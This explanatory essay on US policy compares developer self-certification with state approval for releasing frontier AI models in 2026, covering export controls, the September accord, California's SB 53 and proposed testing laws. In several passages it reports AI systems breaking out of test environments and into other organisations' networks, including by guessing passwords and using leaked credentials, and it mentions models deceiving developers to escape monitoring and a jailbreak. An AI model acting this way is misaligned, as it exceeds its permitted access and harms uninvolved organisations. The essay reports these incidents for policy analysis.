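# Self-certification versus state approval for releasing frontier AI models

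## What is decided when a frontier model is released, and who can decide it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Most companies that build such models are in the United States, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that these companies' newest systems solve complex multi-step problems and write internal code, and that some have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. No general federal law requires a developer to ask permission before letting others use a frontier model. The US government nevertheless intervened in several releases in 2026, and companies, legislators and security officials now disagree about whether the developer, a public authority acting under a statute, or the state's security agencies should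 decide on releases.

The question is hard because the same model can be used for both defence and attack. The clearest example is finding security flaws in software, which are errors that let an outsider do something the program's owner never meant to allow. Defenders and attackers search for these flaws in much the same way, by reading the code, guessing where it might fail and testing the guess. A defender then has to write a fix and install it on every machine that runs the program, which can take months. An attacker has to write a tool that exploits the flaw, and then needs only one machine that hasn't been fixed. A lot therefore depends on which side gets a capable model first, and how long before the other side does.

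Anthropic faced this problem in April 2026 with its model Claude Mythos Preview. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the model reportedly found weaknesses in widely used systems that human researchers had missed for decades, and Anthropic judged it too dangerous for the public. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that US officials grew more worried after Anthropic warned that criminals could use the same skill to attack critical networks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares frontier models to sensors, lasers and avionics, which have civilian and military uses and fall under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among states on the export of such goods. The comparison is useful but loose, because a model can be sent abroad as a file or used from abroad without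 being moved.

Testing can show that a model is good at finding flaws, but not who will run it or against whose systems. A release decision is therefore partly a decision about which users get the model, in what order, and under what conditions.

### Stages of release, and which ones a company can reverse

Release means making a model available outside the company that built it. Before release, staff use the model for the company's own work, and it can cause harm then too. A rule that applies only at release does not cover this internal use.

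Developers often give selected partners, such as security firms and operators of critical infrastructure, early access to a powerful model so they can fix flaws in their systems before others can use it. Next, developers sell wider access. The model runs on machines that the developer or a cloud provider controls, and customers send it requests over the internet. Some developers also publish the weights, the file of numbers that training produces, which lets anyone with enough hardware run the model privately.

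A company can withdraw access from partners and paying customers, because the weights never leave its control. In June 2026, Anthropic took Claude Fable 5 offline after the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to it, and later restored the service. Withdrawal only stops further use. Users still know about the flaws they have found and still have the code they have written, and customers who rely on the model lose it overnight.

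Nobody can withdraw downloadable weights once they are published, because copies sit on other people's machines, and the owners can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Theft has the same effect, even if the developer never planned to publish the weights. A company can partly correct a mistaken decision about paid access afterwards, at some cost, but any check on downloadable weights has to come before publication. The case for prior review is therefore stronger for weights.

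The timing of a review within this sequence also matters. The June order, Executive Order 14409, set up a voluntary review led by security agencies. Press accounts often describe a window of up to 30 days before public release, but the order's text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), puts the window earlier, before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners".

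### Four questions that describe a release regime

Any arrangement for releasing models has to specify who judges, what standard they apply, who bears the burden of proof, and what the default rule is.

The developer, an auditor, a civilian agency or a security agency may make this judgment. Developers usually know most about their own models and gain most from releasing them. Outsiders have less financial interest in the release, but they need to be given access and may lack the necessary skills or secret intelligence. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey who wants mandatory reviews, argues that private testing organisations have neither the capacity nor the security clearances to replace the government, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

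Release standards differ in which risks they cover and whether they are public. The June order covers cyber capabilities, which the government measures with a classified benchmark. Gottheimer's bill, the American AI Security Act, would add help with chemical, biological and radiological weapons. The White House finalised its testing framework in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller AI companies were unhappy with this. There is a real argument for secrecy, since a published test of attack skills could instruct attackers, and developers could train their models to do well on it. But a company that cannot read the standard cannot prepare for it and has little basis for contesting the result.

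When the evidence leaves room for doubt, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. The release is blocked if the developer must show that the model is safe enough, but goes ahead if the state must show that it is dangerous. Such doubt is likely to be common. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves), told the Associated Press that a test that checks only the booking would pass an agent that booked the correct flight, even if it made a serious mistake along the way (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026).

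The default rule determines what happens when the reviewer has not answered by the deadline. Under Gottheimer's bill, for example, the National Security Agency would have 30 days to evaluate a model, with a possible 30-day extension. The developer could generally deploy the model only if it carried out the agency's recommendations, but if the government missed the deadline, the developer could deploy anyway. A shortage of reviewers would therefore lead to models being released unexamined. If silence meant refusal instead, the same shortage would keep models off the market even though no official had found anything wrong with them. The default thus also determines who is harmed by understaffing and, presumably, who lobbies for the reviewer's budget.

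Different answers lead to five general types of regime. Under self-certification, the developer tests its own model, declares that it meets a standard and releases it without anyone's permission. Under a third-party audit, a body that is neither the developer nor the state also examines the model. Under a notice rule, the developer tells the state about a planned release and waits for a fixed period, during which the state may object. Under state approval, the developer may not release a model until a public authority agrees. Under discretionary control, the state intervenes in a release without published criteria, time limits or a route of appeal.

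| Type of regime | Who judges | By what standard | Who carries the burden of proof | Default rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certification | The developer | The developer's own standard, or one it has agreed to | Anyone who wants to stop the release must show a danger | No outside review, so the release proceeds |
| Self-certification with a third-party audit | The developer, with an auditor's findings in hand | A standard known to developer and auditor | The developer must satisfy the auditor, though a bad finding stops the release only if the rules say so | The release usually proceeds without the finished audit |
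| Notice followed by a waiting period | The developer, unless the state objects in time | Grounds for objection, which the rules may or may not publish | The state must give a reason to object | The release proceeds |
| State approval | A public authority | Criteria in a law or regulation | The developer must show that the model meets them | The model stays unreleased |
| Discretionary control | Officials, case by case | None that the developer can consult | The developer, without knowing what would suffice | No deadline exists; a restriction lasts until officials lift it |

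Actual arrangements mix these types. The September accord, a set of voluntary commitments that six technology companies signed at the White House, adds auditors to self-certification. The June order is closest to a notice rule, but developers do not have to take part. Gottheimer's bill works like state approval until the deadline passes and like a notice rule afterwards.

A regime can also be voluntary in law but less so in practice. The commentary on Mondaq asks how free developers are to refuse the June order's review, given that the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's models ten days after the president signed the order. That is a fair question, although Anthropic had shown the government its model beforehand and still faced the controls. This may weaken developers' incentive to cooperate.

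### Two distrusts

Developers fear how officials would use the power to hold a model back. An agency that need not give reasons could punish a company that had displeased the government, favour a competitor, or take so long that the product lost its value. The government also has its own interest in the models because it wants to use them. The Congressional Research Service notes that a presidential memorandum of 5 June tells the government to make the most advanced ones broadly available to national security professionals. Anthropic was already in a legal dispute with the government over limits on military use of its technology when the Commerce Department acted against it. OpenAI complied in June with a request to restrict its new model to customers whom the administration had approved, but said that such a process should not become "the long-term default". Developers seem to object more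 to open-ended discretion than to oversight itself. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that the leaders of both companies separately called for tighter rules on 30 November.

Security officials fear losing control of a technology that could decide conflicts. A company that certifies its own models also decides when a new means of breaking into computer networks reaches the market, and it does so under pressure from competitors and investors. Officials might learn of the capability too late to protect their networks, or a foreign adversary might obtain it as soon as they do. O'Brien reports that David Sacks, an investor who co-leads President Trump's technology advisory council, complained that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos". Sacks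 was assigning blame, but the episode also counts in Anthropic's favour because the company volunteered the warning. A security official could still reasonably conclude that the government's knowledge depended on a private company's willingness to speak. The unauthorised cyberattacks by AI systems give officials another reason to doubt that developers can vouch for what they build.

### The main American bodies

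- The National Security Agency (NSA) is the Defense Department's agency for electronic intelligence and cybersecurity; under the June order its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
- The Commerce Department administers export controls and can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is Commerce's civilian unit for testing AI models; by October it had become CAISSI, with "Super Intelligence" in its name.

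The new name follows an executive order of 29 September that directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). For now, the two terms have the same legal meaning.

### Chronology, April to December 2026

- April: Anthropic limits Claude Mythos Preview to a few dozen companies and the US government.
- 2 June: President Trump signs the June order.
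- 12 June: The Commerce Department imposes export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic takes both offline.
- 26 June: OpenAI restricts GPT-5.6 Sol to approved customers; the government lets a small group use Mythos 5 again.
- 30 June: The Commerce Department lifts its controls on both Anthropic models, by Mondaq's dating.
- 4 August: Officials and leading AI companies meet at the White House to discuss the regulation of frontier models.
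- 25 September: Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relays reports that Britain's AI Security Institute will not get to test the two companies' new models.
- 29 September: Six companies sign the September accord.
- 4 October: Trump announces a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy, which is to report within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).
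- 12 October: The administration plans to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to a press report in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.
- 3 November: Democrats win both houses of Congress for the term that begins in January, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, record.
- 10 November: Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduce the American AI Security Act.
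- 30 November: Anthropic announces a six-week delay to its latest frontier model to strengthen safeguards, as Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports.
- 3 December: The accord's signatories agree to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

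## The case for certification by the developer

The September accord opened with the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, which is the basis of self-certification. President Trump put it more bluntly that day, telling reporters, "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing," and adding that the companies understood they had to do it, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Defenders of self-certification think a company should judge its own model and answer to the law afterwards if it lied or was reckless. They don't generally claim that frontier models are harmless, but they think an official veto before release would do more harm than good.

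### Why its supporters reject prior approval

The developer has trained the model, tested it for months and kept the records, while an outside examiner has to learn in weeks what the developer's staff already know. Even people who want the state to check companies' claims accept this. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, describes frontier companies as holding much of the relevant technical expertise, and treats that as a reason to let them design their own risk management. This is a good argument for having the developer do the testing, but a weaker one for letting it make the final decision, because a company can share what it knows with someone who has no financial stake in the outcome. The case for self-certification therefore rests mostly on what its supporters expect to go wrong when somebody else decides.

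Supporters of developer certification expect government rules to become outdated. Londoño, an analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in October 2026 that rules set in advance tend to prescribe too much and hold back innovation, whereas companies can adapt voluntary commitments as their systems change. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, for example, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). If developers learn to reach the same capability with less computation, dangerous models will fall below the threshold. The state's Department of Technology can recommend a new definition each year, but only the legislature can adopt it.

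People who want stricter law also complain that statutes go stale. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticises the statute for lacking a way to update itself, and proposes giving agencies the authority to set and enforce standards. An agency could then revise a standard without waiting for legislators, so the staleness argument is stronger against writing technical details into a statute than against state approval itself.

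Delay is a more serious worry. Officials take public blame when a dangerous model they approved does damage, but nobody complains when they hold back a useful one, because the people it would have helped never find out. Those people include defenders who could have fixed security flaws in their systems sooner. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, a May 2026 article for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Castro points out that developers often measure their development cycles in months, while the Federal Aviation Administration's safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years. He adds that other countries would go on producing frontier models, some with downloadable weights, so review would burden American companies while determined attackers got similar tools elsewhere.

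The aircraft comparison is extreme, since Gottheimer's bill would allow a review of two months at most. That is still long in a market where products last less than a year. The strength of the point about foreign models depends on how far behind they are. If they trail by a few weeks, a two-month review mostly gives someone else the lead. If they trail by a year, the United States loses little from the same review, and defenders get a head start.

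Castro's remaining argument concerns abuse. He was replying to Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, who had said that the administration was studying an order that would require advanced AI systems to be "proven safe" before release, much as the Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines. Castro thinks the analogy is wrong because a drug acts physically on someone's body, while a model is an information product, closer to software, publishing or speech. The United States has long rejected requiring government approval before publication, and relies on liability for fraud, defamation or incitement afterwards. Even a narrow exception, the rule that former national security officials must submit their books for review, has produced years of disputes over delays and cuts.

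Castro also expects a permission system to make technical decisions political and companies to compete on their standing with regulators instead of the quality of their models. He asks readers to imagine the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) if officials could easily have held up everything the company wanted to sell.

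The comparison with speech is weakest where the stakes are highest. Publishing a model's weights resembles publishing a book, but liability afterwards is a poor remedy for a release that nobody can undo, especially if the damage exceeds what the company could pay. Selling access to a model is more like running a service than publishing. The worry about politics is stronger, but it doesn't settle the matter in favour of self-certification, because officials in a country without an approval law can still block a release using powers that legislators wrote for other purposes. A month after Castro's article, export controls led Anthropic to take two models offline, although no licensing law existed.

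Castro objects to making developers wait for a government decision before they release a model, but he supports government testing. He wants Congress to give CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, more money to evaluate frontier models in partnership with their developers, most of whom already take part voluntarily. He also wants a large effort to repair insecure software, arguing that attackers were exploiting old and unpatched systems long before frontier models made such attacks cheaper.

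### The September accord, layer by layer

Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord on 29 September. Its text is about one page long. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the four "layers of controls and audits" that each company is to set up.

The first layer consists of internal controls, which apply during both training and deployment. Companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intended) in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They are also to ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. Infosecurity Magazine links that clause to recent disclosures by three signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got out of test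 environments and into other organisations' systems, and Meta and OpenAI had reported incidents of their own.

The second layer is an internal team that checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds. Banks have a similar arrangement, in which the people who take risks do not judge whether they have stayed within the limits. The team's effectiveness will depend on its standing inside the company, and the accord's only instruction on this is that the company should "empower" it.

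For the third layer, each company brings in an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended". Because the company decides what is intended, an auditor could give a good report to weak controls that work as planned. Londoño sees it as a strength that companies can choose their auditor without a government licensing requirement, because licensing would bring back the delays and rigidity that the accord avoids.

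The fourth layer is an independent committee of the company's board of directors. It receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and it must make sure the company deals with the issues they raise. This is the only layer that involves people with authority over the chief executive. However, the accord does not require the committee to approve releases or the company to hold a model back while a problem remains open.

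Londoño sees two benefits in the whole structure. Auditors may find a flaw in a company's procedures before it hurts anyone. If something goes wrong, judges can use the record to distinguish recklessness from an honest accident or a gap in the best practice at the time. The second benefit deserves more attention than it usually gets, because the developer otherwise holds nearly all the evidence about what it knew and when.

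For two months the accord had no timetable. Trump's AI task force and the signatories agreed on one on 3 December, and CNA gives its terms as the White House announced them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and "will aim" to have its independent board committee meet to review compliance.

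The sequence is a little odd, because the auditor arrives a month before the company must have minimum standards to audit. Companies may sensibly want the auditor's help in writing the standards, but that would make the auditor less independent when it later applies them. The timetable also demands less than it might seem to, since AP notes that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to.

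The accord contains no penalties. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism, and Trump called the document "morally binding". The accord also lacks a common standard. Nobody has defined a "robust" control, and the minimum standards due in January are internal, so six companies could adopt six different versions. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which may in time produce a common standard.

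A former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which negotiates binding security agreements with companies, goes further in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. By law, CFIUS agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The former official argues that the accord by itself meets none of these conditions. It says the companies "believe" that each of them "should" implement the layers, and in the former official's view a government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody can prove them false. This is slightly too harsh, since the accord also says that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". But the criticism of the companies' incentives holds, because the accord does nothing to make it less profitable to push ahead with dangerous capabilities.

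For developers, the largest gap is that the state promises nothing in return. Londoño, who supports the accord, asks whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action, which agency decides whether controls are robust enough, and whether a company that falls short would face a fine or a ban through export controls. The document does not address these questions. A developer could complete all four layers, and officials could still block its release the following week. This offers little to companies whose main fear is arbitrary restriction, unless they expect good behaviour to earn them goodwill.

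The signatories don't seem to agree on what they signed. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the pact only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called it a significant positive step that should give people more confidence in the technology. The text allows either reading because it leaves open whether Congress should later turn the four layers into law.

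### How deception law can bind a company to its word

Londoño responds to the missing penalties by pointing out that the companies made their promise in public. Federal law forbids businesses to deceive their customers, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against a company that claims one thing and does another, even without a statute on AI. Roughly, it has to show that the company made a misleading claim that mattered to customers. Suppose a hospital chooses a developer's model partly because the developer advertises that outside auditors check its controls. If no auditor ever came, the FTC could act against the developer, even though the developer was free not to hire one.

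A case of this kind depends on how exact the promise was. The FTC could easily establish whether a company hired an auditor by 31 December, but would struggle to prove that it did not "believe" in robust controls. The December timetable has therefore made the accord more enforceable than it was in September, at least if the companies repeat the dates in their own statements to customers. The White House announced the dates, and the FTC would have an easier case if the companies had stated them themselves.

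Baker Botts reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies over potentially unfair or deceptive practices, and that lawyers expect the agency to compel executives to testify and hand over documents. The investigation followed a series of incidents in which AI systems broke into other organisations' computers. It will not test the accord directly, because none of the accord's deadlines has passed yet.

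Deception law gives companies a perverse incentive to promise less, because liability depends on whether their conduct matched their statements. Enforcement is also slow and usually comes after the release. Officials decide whether to bring a case, and they may have their own reasons for choosing one target over another. Ferguson is a vice chair of the president's AI task force, which is considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies. Londoño warns that without clear limits on enforcement, the executive would have wide latitude to punish developers with little justification. Self-certification relies on deception law for its force, so it could bring back the discretion that its supporters wanted to avoid.

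### California's publish-and-report law

A statute can address the first of these weaknesses by requiring disclosure. California did this in September 2025 with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Anthropic supported. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), lets developers decide for themselves whether a model is fit for release, but requires them to publish how they decide and to follow what they publish.

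The law places the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model above the 10^26 threshold and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

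The framework must describe how the company sets the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it reviews them before deploying a model, and how it uses third parties to assess the risks. It must also cover the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models internally. The legislature left the thresholds to each company, which may decide how much risk is too much provided that it publishes the decision.

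A large developer that deploys a new model must publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. It may publish the report "before, or concurrently with" the deployment, and if it releases both at once, nobody has time to object beforehand. The developer may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must explain the redactions and keep the full version for five years.

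Other information goes to the state in confidence. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they propose. Frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Starting in January 2027, the office will publish an annual summary without company names.

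The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of model weights, tampering with them and loss of control of a model count only if they cause death or injury. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, provided this happens outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour and shows materially greater catastrophic risk. A model that broke into another company's network, injured nobody and did less than $1 billion in damage would probably not qualify unless it had also deceived its developer. Several of the incidents that alarmed Washington in 2026 seem to fit this description. The narrowness was deliberate. A California Assembly committee analysis lists, among the amendments to the bill, one that limited certain categories of incident to those that cause harm.

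A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a materially false statement about its risks or breaks its own framework. A statement does not count as false if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The maximum was $10 million before the amendments. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company in the "large" category, and much less for the leading developers.

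The clause about breaking one's own framework matters most to the case for self-certification because it turns a document the company wrote for itself into a legal duty. The state has to show only that the company departed from its own text. Someone still has to notice the departure, so the law forbids developers to retaliate against employees responsible for safety who report a violation or a serious danger to the authorities. It also requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. Contractors had the same protection from retaliation in an earlier draft but lost it, according to the Assembly's analysis.

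A year after the law passed, Ziosi and her co-authors describe its method as "trust but verify": companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check the claims. They defend it partly because legislators who act early may lock in bad rules, while those who wait may leave people exposed, so a law that produces evidence about the risks is useful whatever comes next. But they regard much of the outcome as still open. California has to decide which companies the policy should cover, how detailed a framework must be, and how officials should sort incident reports. They also want the state to strengthen the organisations that can evaluate models and to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. For now, the companies' part of the arrangement is further along than the public checks. Several contributors have close ties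 to the parties involved. One writer now works at the Office of Emergency Services, another works at Anthropic, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI.

New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to an April 2026 commentary on Mondaq. MultiState (2025) called the bill similar to SB 53 while it awaited Governor Kathy Hochul's signature. The version that the legislature first passed went further in one respect. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, it would have required companies to avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. Companies would not have written that standard themselves, and a court could have applied it against a company's own judgment. The text changed before it became final, and Ziosi and her co-authors now count New York, along with Illinois, among the states whose frameworks SB 53 inspired.

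### When a company withdraws its promise

The obvious objection is that a company can take back a voluntary promise, and will want to do so just when keeping it becomes expensive. The accord's predecessor, a set of voluntary commitments on testing and security that the Biden administration obtained from leading developers in 2023, shows the problem. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies intended these commitments to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues. No such federal law followed. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* (2024) reports that after the November 2024 presidential election, reporters asked 16 signatories whether they would stand by the pledges, and only some explicitly said yes. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Declining to comment did not mean a company had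 withdrawn, and several companies had reported progress by then, but customers could no longer tell which promises still stood.

Supporters of self-certification can reply that a public promise binds a company until the company withdraws it. A company that quietly stops keeping its promise is deceiving its customers, so it has to either comply or announce that it is giving up the promise, which would hurt its reputation with customers, employees and investors. This argument is stronger in California, where the law requires large developers to have a framework. They can change the framework but not withdraw it, and they must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

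This addresses the secret weakening of a safety policy, but a developer can still weaken its policy openly. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that a company can publish an updated policy whenever it finds the current one inconvenient. The 30-day window makes this easier, since a developer could relax a threshold, release the model under the new rule and publish its reasons afterwards. The risk summary due at release might reveal the change, but nobody could use it to stop the release. Embarrassment is less likely to deter a company that has more to gain, so a developer that is weeks behind a competitor may accept the bad press.

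The reply also applies only to companies that signed the accord, because a new developer that never signed has no promise to withdraw. Londoño suggests that courts might eventually treat the four layers as the standard of care for the whole industry, so that a company without them would look negligent after an accident, but concedes that this would take time and litigation. SB 53 covers newcomers once they pass its thresholds, but it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. It also gives way to federal law, so Congress could release every developer from SB 53 by passing a weaker national law that overrides it.

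## The case for approval by a public authority under law

California's SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer that breaks its own safety framework, but it doesn't give any official the power to stop a release. Supporters of state approval want Congress to create that power. A civilian agency or government-licensed testers would examine each frontier model before release, and developers could not legally release a model that failed. Supporters argue that some harms are too large to settle in court afterwards. Officials also already block releases without a statute, and supporters expect a statute to restrain them.

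### Why lawsuits may come too late

Liability deters a company when a court can put a price on the damage and the company can pay it. Neither condition holds in the worst cases. Money cannot bring back the dead, and a company cannot pay more than it owns, so once the possible damage exceeds that sum, the threat of a lawsuit gives it no further reason to take care. Biological weapons are the main example. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei warns that severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyberattacks, because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders and a catastrophe could be far worse.

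The people who bear these risks often have no dealings with the developer. Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May during a test of its hacking skills, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The model guessed passwords in one case and found login details in a public repository in the other two. A customer can weigh what a model offers against its dangers, but these three companies had presumably made no such choice. This also bears on the comparison with medicines, which Castro rejected. The law demands evidence of safety before anyone may sell a drug, even though patients usually choose their drugs with a doctor's advice, while a company whose network an AI system breaks into has not chosen to take the risk at all.

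Competition also discourages a developer from waiting when it suspects its model is unsafe, because it loses ground if its rivals carry on. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes Amodei as calling Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial", because US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at what it called a "real competitive cost", and that it complains of making major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. If the law made everyone wait, a cautious company would lose much less ground to its American rivals.

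The companies could try to agree among themselves to slow down, but antitrust law might treat such a pact as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. A statute would settle that question, but it would not remove the competitive pressure. Boeing hid the limitations of its 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, even though aircraft already needed official clearance.

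### Replacing a veto that officials already have

In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that the United States vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public and should do the same with its most powerful AI models. Medicines and nuclear plants fit this argument, but cars are a better precedent for self-certification, because American carmakers certify their own vehicles and the safety regulator can order recalls afterwards.

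Sexton's stronger argument concerns the June export controls. He points out that the directive against Claude Fable 5 came after another company found a jailbreak (a way round the model's safeguards) and alerted officials who had taken no part in the earlier testing, not after a systematic evaluation. He considers OpenAI's GPT-5.5 similarly capable, and asks whether a similar warning about that model would have led to a similar order. He also argues that the government already has a veto over releases, in reply to critics who fear that an approval law would give it one.

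Sexton wants Congress to require an independent judgment, before each release, of whether the model is safe. CAISI or government-licensed private auditors would make this judgment and would consult the intelligence agencies, which may hold relevant secrets. Any decision to block a model would be time-limited, as reversible as possible, and explained to the public as fully as practicable. Defenders of critical infrastructure would get access before everyone else. Sexton would also raise CAISI's budget from $15 million a year to at least $100 million.

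This remedy is incomplete because an approval law would not repeal the export controls that the Commerce Department used in June, and Sexton proposes no limit on them in his memo. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, and Sexton concedes that a president could use authority over releases for reasons other than safety. To protect developers as he intends, Congress would probably have to make the statutory process the only way officials can block a release on safety grounds, perhaps with a narrow exception for emergencies.

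### Anthropic's proposal of June 2026

Anthropic had asked for a legal veto shortly before export controls served as an improvised veto against the company. On 10 June, two days before the controls, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted the June order to go further and make testing mandatory. The company published a legislative proposal on testing alongside his essay and promised to back it with substantial funds.

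Amodei now wants AI regulation to resemble the work of the Federal Aviation Administration, and he describes this change as a response to new evidence. In 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected legislators to write rules that missed the real risks, so it supported disclosure laws such as SB 53. He had seen the same problem in the company's own voluntary safety policy. If a developer gives itself a fixed list of requirements for future models, he writes, 95 per cent of its compliance effort may well go to requirements that matter very little, while some of the biggest risks never appear on the list. He thinks Claude Mythos Preview has since shown beyond doubt that the risks are real.

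Under the proposal, as Amodei summarises it, a qualified third party would have to test every model above a threshold of training compute. His summary gives no figure for the threshold. The tests would cover four risks:

- cybersecurity;
- biological weapons;
- loss of control of AI systems;
- automated research and development, in which AI does the work of AI researchers and could make the other three risks grow faster.

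The tester could be a government agency, or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. If the results showed that a model presented unacceptable risks, the government could "block or deter" its deployment. Amodei also writes that a release "should be blocked or reversed" if the model falls short, so the power would also cover models already on the market. Developers would have to protect their weights from theft, regularly attack their own systems to find weaknesses, and report safety incidents promptly. The list of risks leaves out chemical and radiological weapons, which Gottheimer's bill would cover.

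The summary is unclear about who bears the burden of proof. In one place Amodei wants the government to block models that do not meet high standards of safety, so the developer would have to show that its model meets them. In another, the government may block a model it has found to present unacceptable risks, so officials would have to show the danger. He also mentions no deadline for the government's decision, and therefore no rule for what happens if it misses one. Compulsory testing and a power to block do not quite amount to state approval. If a developer may release its model after testing unless the government objects, the arrangement is a notice rule with a veto.

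Amodei would limit the government's power to the four risks and add protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, though he does not describe those protections. When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *american government takes down claude*). The company still supported a legal veto on the day officials shut down its models, which is some evidence that it meant what it had proposed. But it also had an interest in saying so, because such a statute would have given it grounds to contest the order.

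### The statements of 30 November

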